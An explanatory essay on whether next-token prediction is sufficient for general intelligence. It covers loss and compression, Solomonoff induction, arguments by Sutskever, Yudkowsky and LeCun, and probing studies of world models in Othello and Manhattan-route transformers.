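# Is Next-Token Prediction Enough for General Intelligence?

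## Next-token prediction and what it would mean for it to be sufficient

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each token, or piece of text, that could come next. Engineers start training nearly all such models with next-token prediction. They run enormous quantities of text through the network and adjust it step by step so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The idea goes back to Claude Shannon's work on information around 1950, long before anyone could build a machine that did it well.

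Prominent researchers flatly disagree about whether this kind of training can produce general intelligence, meaning roughly the broad competence that people have. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a surprising amount is about what "sufficient" means.

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A token is the unit that a model reads and writes. It is usually a word or part of a word, but it can also represent a patch of an image or a small movement of a robot's arm. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives an example of next-token prediction in which, after "The Earth revolves around the", a good model assigns high probability to "sun" and very little to unrelated words. This requires some knowledge of grammar and at least one fact about the solar system.

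Probabilities for single tokens are all one needs to get the probability of a whole text. By the chain rule of probability,

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". This is an identity, with no approximation in it. It holds for any distribution over sequences, so a perfect next-token predictor exists in principle for any kind of text, including text that its writer planned backwards from the last line. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this the most tempting defence of the method. They also stress its limit: the chain rule guarantees that the predictor exists, and leaves open whether training will find it.

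Training needs a score, and the score is the cross-entropy loss, also known as log loss:

loss = −log₂ (probability the model gave to the true next token)

Suppose the next token is "sun" and the model gave it probability 0.25. The loss is −log₂ 0.25, which is 2 bits. A probability of 0.5 would have cost 1 bit, certainty would have cost nothing, and a probability of 0.01 would have cost about 6.6 bits. Because logarithms turn products into sums, losses add up along a passage. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 cost 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits, and the model's probability for the three together is 1/64, or 2⁻⁶. So lowering the total loss and raising the probability of the real text are the same thing. (Many papers use natural logarithms, which changes the unit and nothing else.)

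The loss depends only on the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. It has no term for truth or usefulness, so training favors true and useful text only to the extent that people wrote it.

During training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, a method known as teacher forcing. When generating text, it instead takes each token it produces as input for the next, which is called autoregressive generation. People often use "next-token prediction" for both, and Bachmann and Nagarajan rightly complain that the debate conflates them. An objection to the training method may not apply to the generation method, and vice versa.

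### From base model to working system

A model trained only by next-token prediction is called a base model. Given the opening "Once upon a time, a brave hero", it continues the story. The 2024 New Atlantis essay *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* recounts that most language models before ChatGPT were roughly of this kind, and that they tended to drift from sounding like a helpful assistant to sounding like a Reddit commenter. They were working as trained, since much of the internet sounds like that.

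Developers then train the base model on requests paired with answers they chose for their quality. This imitation stage uses the same loss on a much smaller and better dataset, so it is still next-token prediction.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the version used for ChatGPT, people compared pairs of answers and said which they preferred. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict those preferences, and training then adjusted the language model's parameters to raise the predicted scores. Scores can also come from another AI model, or from a grader who checks each step of a mathematical solution. The model still generates one token at a time, but it is trained to raise its score, with no true next token to match.

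Finally, there is the harness, the software that gives a finished model inputs, memory and tools and carries out the actions it specifies. A harness involves no training, but it can change results drastically. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model, at the same effort setting, scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games with a harness that let it carry notes forward and 98.6% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. This raises the question of which score reflects the model's intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), recommends testing the whole system, including its tools, but acknowledges that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when they pick up a calculator.

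The phrase "just a next-token predictor" therefore accurately describes a current model's output and the first two stages of its training, but not its reinforcement learning.

### Four claims under one word

Someone who holds that next-token prediction is sufficient might mean any of four things.

The most abstract version of the claim is that next-token prediction is sufficient *in the limit*, meaning that a perfect next-token predictor would be generally intelligent. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended something close to this in 2023, arguing that predicting text well enough requires understanding what produced it. The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, which weighs every possible program as an explanation of the data so far. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) notes that this method eventually does as well as any computable predictor on any sequence,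 but that no computer can run it. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a more practical result. It shows that if some test can distinguish a model's longer passages from real ones, the model's next-token loss can still be reduced, so a low enough loss constrains long passages as well as the next word. Neither result shows that perfect prediction of *text* would amount to general intelligence, which would require a further argument about what text contains.

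Sufficiency *in practice* is the much stronger claim that predicting the text we have, with computing power we can afford, yields general intelligence with no other training. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who now chairs AMI Labs, holds that training on text alone will never reach human-level AI, according to *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report of a recent interview. Developers who spend heavily on reinforcement learning evidently don't assume that next-token prediction is enough either.

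Many optimists believe next-token prediction is sufficient *as a foundation*, meaning that a base model plus post-training (everything after the base model, including imitation and reinforcement learning) can reach general intelligence without a new paradigm. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, or AGI, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). If he is right, the foundation claim is true. LeCun also rejects this claim and regards large language models as a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). Theory does not yet settle the disagreement. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes how such varied abilities emerge from a simple prediction loss as still "incompletely understood".

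Last, next-token prediction might be sufficient *as a format*, meaning that a system that outputs one token at a time can express any intelligent behaviour, however it was trained. This has been proved, or very nearly so. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) start from a Lag system, an old model of computation that reads symbols at the front of a string and appends new ones at the end by fixed rules. Language models generate text in much the same way. One Lag system, with 1,857 rules, can imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any algorithm. The researchers found a prompt under which Llama 4, a public model from Meta, executed all 1,857 rules correctly. With an unlimited string as memory, Llama 4 can therefore carry out any computation by chaining its outputs.

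Lewandowski and colleagues then did the same with untrained networks. They had to learn a code for translating the symbols, but they kept the networks fixed at their random starting values. This result makes the format claim about as secure as such a claim can be, but also much less interesting, because we can't learn what training on text achieves from a capacity that random networks also have. They conclude that training makes the machine easier to program.

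The claims differ in strength. If text alone were enough in practice, then text plus post-training would be enough too, and if that combination is enough, then the token format must be adequate. The reverse implications don't hold. A proof that the format is adequate, for example, doesn't support the claim that a base model is enough.

*Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) first argues that next-word prediction *alone* cannot give a model grounding in the physical world or goal-directed behaviour, which challenges its sufficiency in practice. The paper then shifts to an objection about format, arguing that post-training cannot close the gap because its methods "operate within the same autoregressive framework". Reinforcement learning keeps that format but changes what the training rewards, and if the format can express any computation, sharing it is no handicap.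 A better reply is that current architectures lack things like persistent memory. That may well be true, but it is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

The slide happens on the other side as well. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, calls the usual choice between language models and world models (systems that represent how a situation is and how it changes) "unnecessarily binary". He treats a language model as a world model whose states are token sequences and whose only action is to append a token. This seems right as a point about format, but it doesn't show that moving beyond text will be easy in practice, and Dubois doesn't claim that it does. He notes that text is abundant while recordings of labelled actions are scarce, and counts this among the open problems.

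### What would count as general intelligence

The other loose term is AGI. Brockman called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the Astra briefing, according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, takes it to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and expects it in two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala). Both men have access to some of the strongest models, so their disagreement probably isn't only about what the models can do.

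ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of general intelligence, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which it breaks into ten equally weighted abilities drawn from psychometrics. By its scoring, GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 reached 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

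A system that does brilliant mathematics but can't fold a shirt fails ARC Prize's definition, because folding shirts is a skill humans acquire. That inability doesn't count against it under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, which deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch. Under OpenAI's wording, whether the system qualifies depends on how much of the economy consists of tasks like folding shirts.

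All three definitions are open to criticism. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that human abilities are themselves specialised, so a standard based on people can't be a standard of generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a narrower criticism of definitions like ARC Prize's, which is that their accompanying tests may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. Still, ARC Prize's definition is the most demanding of the three for a dispute about training, because it covers physical skills and considers how much practice a system needs as well as how well it finally performs.

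### The argument that prediction is not enough

The case against sufficiency comes in many versions, and few writers set it out in full. Put together from its usual parts, it runs:

1. Text records only part of the world.
2. Prediction rewards matching what someone wrote, not achieving anything.
3. A predictor never learns from its own actions.
4. General intelligence needs all three of the missing things: knowledge of the world beyond text, training towards achievement, and learning from action.
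5. Embodied tasks, such as folding laundry or driving, expose the lack.
6. Therefore next-token prediction is not sufficient for general intelligence.

The premise that text is only a partial record of the world counts against sufficiency in practice. It also counts against sufficiency in the limit if the perfect predictor predicts only text, because no amount of skill can recover information that left no trace in the text. It doesn't count against the format, because tokens can also encode images and movements. It doesn't count against the foundation claim either, if later training can supply what the text left out.

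Prediction rewards matching, by the definition of the loss above. This is a problem for the in-practice claim, and for the in-limit claim if perfect matching could fall short of competence. The foundation claim appears unaffected, because reinforcement learning rewards results.

Much the same is true of learning from one's own actions. A base model trains on other people's text and gets no data on what its own outputs would have led to, which is a problem for sufficiency in practice. It is also a problem in the limit, unless a perfect predictor could already work out how its actions would turn out. Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own actions. But on a stronger reading of the premise, a generally intelligent system must keep learning after its developers have finished with it, as people do. That would threaten the foundation claim too, and a critic would cite evidence like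 those zeros for long-term memory storage.

The premise about what general intelligence needs is not by itself an objection to any of the four claims, but the other premises prove nothing without it. Its plausibility depends on how general intelligence is defined. If AGI means having the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult, with no motor skills required, it isn't obvious that a system must have learned those abilities by acting. The premise is much easier to defend under ARC Prize's definition, which concerns how efficiently a system picks up new skills, but someone would still have to show that prediction can't produce that efficiency.

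The last premise concerns embodied tasks. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) uses folding clothes to illustrate the weakness of language models, and cites the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum's remark that nobody designed them for such chores. LeCun's favourite comparison is with driving. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he pointed out in Seoul in October 2026 that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that drives itself under all conditions. This is an objection to the foundation claim, since the systems that fall short have had every kind of post-training their makers could think of. A critic who went further and held that physical skill cannot come from a sequence of tokens at all would be objecting to the format. Of the five premises, this one is the most vulnerable to new developments, because it depends on what machines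 cannot yet do.

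## What a model must learn to predict text well

The best argument for next-token prediction is that matching what someone wrote is very demanding, though critics tend to treat it as a shallow achievement. Text comes from minds and events, and a model can match it closely only by capturing something of what produced it. Ilya Sutskever made this argument in two interviews in 2023, and many later versions follow his.

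### Sutskever's argument

The day after GPT-4 came out, Sutskever told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that text is "a projection of the world". In the transcript, published by Thompson (2023) as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, he argues that a network that compresses the statistics of text very well learns some representation of the process that produced the text, including people's motives and situations. He had some early evidence from a small network that OpenAI had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, even though nobody had labelled the reviews for mood, because mood helps to predict what comes next.

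His best-known example is a detective novel with a complicated plot and clues that point in several directions. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone in a room to reveal who did it, and the next word is the criminal's name. A model that predicts that word well, he says, must have understood the book.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives a simpler example. A child who hears a teacher begin "three plus three is" can predict the next word by adding, which is the only method that works reliably for sums in general. The essay argues that the training objective explains why a system has its internal machinery but doesn't describe that machinery, just as evolution explains why people have brains but doesn't make every thought about reproduction. This seems right, but if the objective doesn't dictate which algorithm the system learns, it also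 doesn't guarantee a deep one.

Sutskever argues that some tokens cannot be predicted without a model of what produced them, and that training lowers the loss wherever it can, so enough training produces such a model. The first premise is hard to deny, but the second is much less secure, because a finite network may not find such a model even if one would lower the loss.

Sutskever was also more cautious than many who repeat him. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this paradigm would go very far, but that AGI would quite likely not take this exact form. He told Huang that predicting text does not specify how a model should behave, which is why OpenAI added further training. So he wasn't arguing that next-token prediction is enough in practice.

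### Prediction as compression

Sutskever means "compression" literally. A method called arithmetic coding turns any next-token predictor into a program for shrinking files, and the size of the compressed file is the model's total loss on the text.

In the earlier example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 took 6 bits in all. To encode them, the coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first token a slice as wide as its probability. It keeps the true token's slice, which has width 1/2, and divides it the same way among the possible second tokens. The true second token gets a quarter of that slice, and the true third token gets an eighth of what is left, so the final slice has width 1/64. The compressed text is a binary fraction of about six digits that identifies this slice. Anyone with the same model can recover the tokens exactly by repeating the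 divisions and checking which slice the fraction falls in each time.

In general,

length of the compressed text ≈ −log₂ P(x₁, …, xₙ) = sum of the losses on each token

with at most a bit or two of overhead for the whole text. As Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, put it, developers of language models are already using "a maximum-compression objective".

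Good compression depends on finding structure. A table of planetary positions takes up much less space as a law of motion plus some starting values than as raw digits. If prediction is compression, then a model that predicts such tables well must have found something that serves the same purpose as the law, although it may be a clumsy substitute.

Delétang and colleagues tested how far this ability extends beyond text. They used Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model whose training data consisted of web text, code and books. They cut photographs into greyscale patches of 32 by 64 pixels and recorded speech into short snippets, converted both to strings of characters, and had the model predict them. It compressed the images to 48.0% of their raw size and the speech to 21.0%. PNG, a format designed for images, managed 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, managed 30.3%. (Those are the figures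 in the paper's detailed results. Its abstract gives Chinchilla 43.4% and 16.4%, a discrepancy that doesn't change who won.)

The comparison overstates the compression because it leaves out the size of the model, which is also needed to decompress the files. Chinchilla 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, while each dataset was one gigabyte. With the model included, the compressed images come to about 14,000% of their original size. The model's size would matter little if the dataset were large enough.

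Delétang and colleagues also trained small transformers, with between 200,000 and 3.2 million parameters, on Wikipedia text alone. These compressed other Wikipedia text well, but their "compressed" images were roughly twice the original size and their speech between 1.3 and 2.3 times. Next-token training therefore doesn't automatically produce a model that can find patterns in many kinds of data. Chinchilla's ability to do so came from something about its size and the variety of its training data. Even a model that compresses photographs well need not represent what is in them, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness and the model can save a lot of bits by picking that up as it goes along.

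### The ideal predictor and the agent built on it

Solomonoff induction, the ideal method that weighs every possible program, takes compression to its theoretical extreme. The shorter a program is, the more its predictions count:

S(x) = sum over all programs q of 2^(−length of q) × q(x)

Here x is a sequence, q(x) is the probability that program q gives it, and length is in bits. A 10-bit program starts with a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program with about one in a million. As data come in, programs that predicted badly lose influence.

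Because the sum contains a term for every q, S(x) can't be smaller than any one of those terms. Taking logarithms gives

total loss of S ≤ total loss of q + length of q

for every program q and every sequence, however long. Imagine that the best possible predictor of human writing is a program of 10 billion bits. The ideal predictor, which starts with no information about human writing at all, would lose at most 10 billion bits more than that program *in total*. Spread over 100 trillion tokens, this is 0.0001 bits per token.

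No computer can run this method, however powerful it is. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of a proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence of 0s and 1s by running the predictor and always writing down a digit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. This procedure is itself a program, so some other predictor gets the sequence exactly right, while the original loses at least one bit on every digit.

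No trained network can be a universal predictor. It can still be excellent at predicting the sequences people produce if its built-in biases suit them, and sufficiency in the limit requires only that. But the universal guarantee holds for a predictor that nobody can build, so advocates can't simply assume it applies to a large enough transformer.

There is also a gap that perfect prediction leaves open. Marcus Hutter, who has spent much of his career on the theory of ideal intelligence, describes Solomonoff's method in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) as a solution to all "passive" prediction problems, meaning those in which the predictor only watches. For an agent that acts, Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, had to add something. His theoretical agent, AIXI, works in cycles. It takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical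 reward. A version of Solomonoff's predictor supplies the probability of each possible observation and reward, given the history so far and the action under consideration. A planner then works out which action leads to the highest expected total:

value of an action = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | history, action) × (reward now + best value obtainable afterwards)

The planner chooses the action with the highest value. It calculates the "best value obtainable afterwards" by applying the same rule to every later cycle up to some horizon.

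The planner has to be separate because predictions alone don't determine which action to choose. Consider two levers, where the left one pays a dollar with probability 0.8 and the right one with probability 0.3. An ideal predictor supplies both probabilities, and the left lever is better. If the dollar is replaced with an electric shock, the probabilities stay the same but the right lever becomes better. Choosing a lever therefore also requires a reward, which sets the preference, and a planner that maximises it.

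This is a problem for anyone who thinks prediction alone yields an agent. The obvious answer is that human text is full of people making choices. A model trained on that text can predict what someone with a given aim would do next, and if software carries out the prediction, the system is in effect acting on a choice learned from people. How good such choices can be depends on whether a model can do better than the people it learned from.

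### Surpassing the people in the data

Patel raised the usual objection with Sutskever, that a system trained to predict what people write can match people but maybe not exceed them. Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough model what a person "with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do, even if no such person exists. He argued that the model has learned how people's characteristics shape their behaviour, and can extrapolate to a combination that nobody has. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people, and that this should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

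Sceptics have a good objection to Sutskever's argument. A model is trained to predict existing text, and when a real page contains the words "a very wise person would say", what follows is an ordinary writer's idea of wisdom. A perfect predictor would reproduce that idea, including its limits. To produce something wiser, the model would have to extrapolate beyond the data, and the training loss doesn't measure how good that extrapolation is. It may still be good, but Sutskever's argument gives no way to tell how far beyond the data it stays good.

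Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, has a better argument for the same conclusion, because it doesn't rely on extrapolation. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023), he asks the reader to imagine that somewhere on the internet there is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, then the primes themselves, such as "1022117, 1009, 1013". Someone can easily write this line by choosing two primes and multiplying them, but to predict the primes from the product, a model has to factor 1022117. If the primes have a few hundred digits, the line is still easy to write, but there is no known practical way to factor the product on ordinary computers.

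Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. A scientist writes a results section after running the experiment, but a model has to predict it from the introduction and the methods. A journalist knows what happened that day, but the model has to predict it from the text so far. An essayist may spend hours on a paragraph that the model has to predict in a fixed number of steps per token. People make mistakes without effort, but predicting which mistake someone will make requires a detailed picture of that person. Yudkowsky concludes that no law limits a predictor to the intelligence of the writers it predicts. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same argument against the belief that models can't surpass the smartest human authors.

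This argument shows that the objective has no human ceiling. Yudkowsky also called it a "naked mathematical truth" that a GPT's training task is harder than being a human, and readers objected to that claim in the comments. One reviewer pointed out that being a human has no ceiling either, since a cleverer person does it better, and that the defensible claim is only that human ability isn't enough to solve the prediction task fully. A more important objection was that the lowest possible loss on a task is a poor guide to what a limited system will achieve. People would profit enormously from predicting lottery numbers, but nobody has become good at it. Similarly, the list of primes shows that training would reward superhuman ability, but it gives no reason to think that a model will develop that ability.

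A model trained to predict records of chess games can play better than the players who produced them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers of 50 million parameters on written records of games from the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character from moves and final results, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers limited each model's data to players up to a maximum rating, then measured the model's own rating over 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached roughly 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that limit.

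The improvement depended on how the researchers generated the moves. A setting called temperature controls how strongly generation favours the most probable option. At a temperature of 1, the model picks moves, including blunders, in proportion to their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of the set-up, a perfectly trained model can't beat its best teacher at this temperature, because it averages the teachers. Near zero, the model always plays the move it rates most probable, which turns the average into a majority vote.

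If three players each find the right move in two-thirds of positions, and their mistakes never overlap, then two of the three play correctly in every position. A model that imitates their mix of moves is right two-thirds of the time, no better than any of them, while one that always takes the most popular move is right every time. If all three players make the same mistakes, choosing the most popular move doesn't help, and this is probably what happened to the model capped at 1500. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its data were less varied than those in the weaker players' games. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with added noise, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player with added noise.

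Imitation can therefore exceed its source, but only in a limited way. Zhang and colleagues say that their result comes from removing errors, and that it is not evidence of solutions a human expert couldn't devise. The result also required a change to the sampling, which next-token training did not supply by itself. Language models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, but those models were trained with reinforcement learning as well as prediction.

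### What Malach's theorem assumes

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) studies linear predictors, very simple models that choose each token by taking a weighted sum of the tokens before it. The paper proves that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a dataset on which next-token training will produce a linear predictor that approximates the function. Malach concludes that if some computer program would amount to AGI, then simple next-token training could in theory produce it, given the right data.

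A linear model can compute more if it writes down intermediate tokens before its answer. In a single step, it can't compute XOR, which takes two binary digits a and b and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1, because no weighted sum with a cut-off gets all four cases right. It can compute XOR if it first writes a token c that is 1 only if a and b are both 1. To find c, it only has to check whether a + b is at least 2. The answer is then 1 exactly when a + b − 2c is at least 1, which is another weighted sum with a cut-off. Longer chains of such steps can carry out any efficient computation.

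The intermediate tokens also make learning easier. One example is finding whether the sum of an unknown selection of n digits is odd or even. Given only inputs and answers, standard training methods can need a number of steps that grows like 2ⁿ. If the training data include intermediate results, a linear predictor can learn the task efficiently, and the number of extra tokens grows only like the logarithm of n. Malach used fully worked multiplication examples to train a simple network without the attention mechanism that gives transformers their power. It multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 96.9% of the time, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4 in 2023.

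All of this depends on where the worked examples come from. To prove the theorem, Malach generates the dataset from a model that already simulates the program. Training an AGI this way would therefore require a record of an AGI's intermediate steps, and hence something very like an AGI to begin with. Malach acknowledges that the complexity of learning "did not magically 'disappear'", and that data with such long sequences of steps may be costly or even impossible to get.

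Some human writing, such as textbooks and forum answers, includes worked steps, but authors mostly publish results. Proofs appear without the false starts, and novels without the plotting. Malach's theorem and Yudkowsky's argument support the same side, but this puts them in some tension. Predicting the list of primes takes superhuman ability because the writer left out the work, while Malach's predictors learn easily because their training data include every step. The text that most rewards a model for surpassing its writers also tends to help it least in learning how to do so.

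### The price of a culprit

Sutskever's detective novel example is a good test of how strongly training on prediction pushes a model towards understanding, because one can work out how much solving the mystery would improve the model's predictions.

Take a novel of 100,000 tokens with five suspects, and suppose for simplicity that each name is one token. A model that has followed the style but not the clues gives each suspect a probability of 0.2, and when the name appears it loses log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A model that has solved the case loses almost nothing. Averaged over the book, the brilliant deduction lowers the loss by

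2.3 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.00002 bits per token

Chinchilla 70B compressed Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, or about two-thirds of a bit per character. At that rate, a detective novel of 400,000 characters would take about 265,000 bits. If a model gives the culprit's name a 20% probability on the last page, encoding the name takes 2.3 bits, less than one part in 100,000 of the total. The model could save just as much by raising the probability of every token in the book by about 0.0016%, for example by predicting the author's commas slightly better. It could also save 1.3 of the 2.3 bits without working out the culprit from the clues, if it had learned that crime writers tend to pick the least suspicious character and this raised the probability of the right name to 50%.

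So one model can understand the plot and another not, even though their average losses are almost the same. The proof mentioned earlier shows that a low enough next-token loss constrains long passages as well as single words, but the required reduction in loss can be too small to notice on a training curve. Even the ideal predictor in the example above was allowed 0.0001 bits per token, or 10 bits over a whole novel, which is enough to fail to identify four culprits.

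The average somewhat exaggerates the problem. Training computes the loss token by token, so a missed name produces as large a correction as any other miss of the same size. Knowing the culprit also helps to predict more than one word, since it explains the confession that follows and odd behaviour forty pages back. Most importantly, working out what someone did, and why, from scattered evidence also helps to predict court judgments, medical case reports, gossip and history books. A model that learns this skill once can reduce its loss by a few bits in each of millions of documents. If Sutskever is right about real models as well as ideal ones, it is probably because such skills are useful across so many documents.

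Even a large saving isn't enough if the computation is too hard. On a single line of Yudkowsky's list with two 300-digit primes, a model that could factor the product would save nearly 1,000 bits, as much as it would save by identifying the culprits in more than 400 novels. Next-token training still can't teach a model to do this, because the model would have to discover a fast factoring method and run it within the computation available before the next token. Detective novels present the opposite difficulty, since people can do the reasoning but it saves very few bits.

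A perfect predictor has, by definition, learned every pattern that lowers its loss, however small the reduction or difficult the pattern. A real network finishes training without learning many of these patterns, and we can't tell which ones from its loss alone. To find out whether it predicts the culprit in a mystery by reasoning from the clues or by relying on the habits of crime writers, researchers need to design specific tests or examine its internal representations.

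## Whether trained predictors contain models of the world

To plan, a system needs a world model that represents both the current situation and how each possible action would change it. A chess player, for example, needs to know where the pieces are and how they move. The best-known evidence that predictors contain world models mostly concerns how they represent the current situation.

Researchers look for a model of the world inside a network by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact about the situation the input describes. The probe makes its prediction from the network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. If the probe works on new examples, the activations carry the information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations until the probe gives a different answer, let the network finish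 its computation, and check whether the output fits the altered situation.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves.

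The main training set was 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a sequence of squares such as C5 or E3. Nobody gave the network the rules, the colours or the layout of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because another copy trained without any of the games that open with C5, a quarter of the game tree, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

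They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which take weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong. Probes with one hidden layer did much better, and the best got only 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so most of the computation that turns the moves into a board must have happened in the trained network rather than in the probe.

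For the intervention, Li and colleagues took 1,000 positions and changed the network's activations so that the probe's output for one square changed to a different state. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 2.68 errors per position without the intervention and 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards are better evidence because nothing like them appeared in the network's training.

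A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the representation was simpler than it had looked. The network encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. These labels swap at every move, which is why linear probes for black and white had failed. With the new labels, a linear probe was 99.6% accurate, and the researchers could flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer.

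They also found that the network didn't rely only on its representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, it often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board. It apparently has a shortcut for late positions, when any empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Changing the board representation still changed the predictions, so the network seems to use both.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, have since repeated the work with seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. This refutes the claim that predicting sequences can teach a network only surface statistics. But Othello has only 64 squares with three states each, and 20 million random games cover it very well.

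### Taxi routes in Manhattan

A network can pass this kind of test and still have a poor model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) study worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street maps. They prove that a predictor has recovered such a world completely if it allows exactly the valid next tokens after every possible sequence. This supports the view that perfect next-token prediction is enough to learn a world, at least a small one. But a predictor that has learned nothing can come very close to that standard.

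Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, but it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

For a more realistic test, Vafa and colleagues generated routes through Manhattan between the start and end points of real taxi rides, and wrote each one as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one transformer on shortest routes and another on random walks. Both produced valid routes for nearly all new pairs of points, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. Probes could predict the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

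A network with a coherent street map should allow the same continuations after any two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. On a test of this, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. A street map reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Real routes with random errors added at the network's error rate gave a map much closer to the true one, so occasional mistakes don't explain these flaws.

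Then they added detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random valid direction that kept the destination reachable. The share of journeys that stayed valid was as follows.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
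| 75% | 0% | 74% |

People usually cite this study for the collapse in the middle column. The right-hand column complicates both sides' arguments. The network with the nonsensical map performed well even when half its turns were detours, so an incoherent map can still be useful.

The variety of the training data probably matters more than the quantity. The random-walk network was larger and had about 40 times as much data, but those differences probably don't fully explain its advantage, because a third network of the same size, trained on 1.7 billion tokens of nearly shortest routes, also completed no valid journeys when half its turns were detours. Wrong turns, and the streets beyond them, appear constantly in random walks but almost never in shortest routes. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where the network trained on random games passed their tests and another that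 Li and colleagues had trained on championship games failed them.

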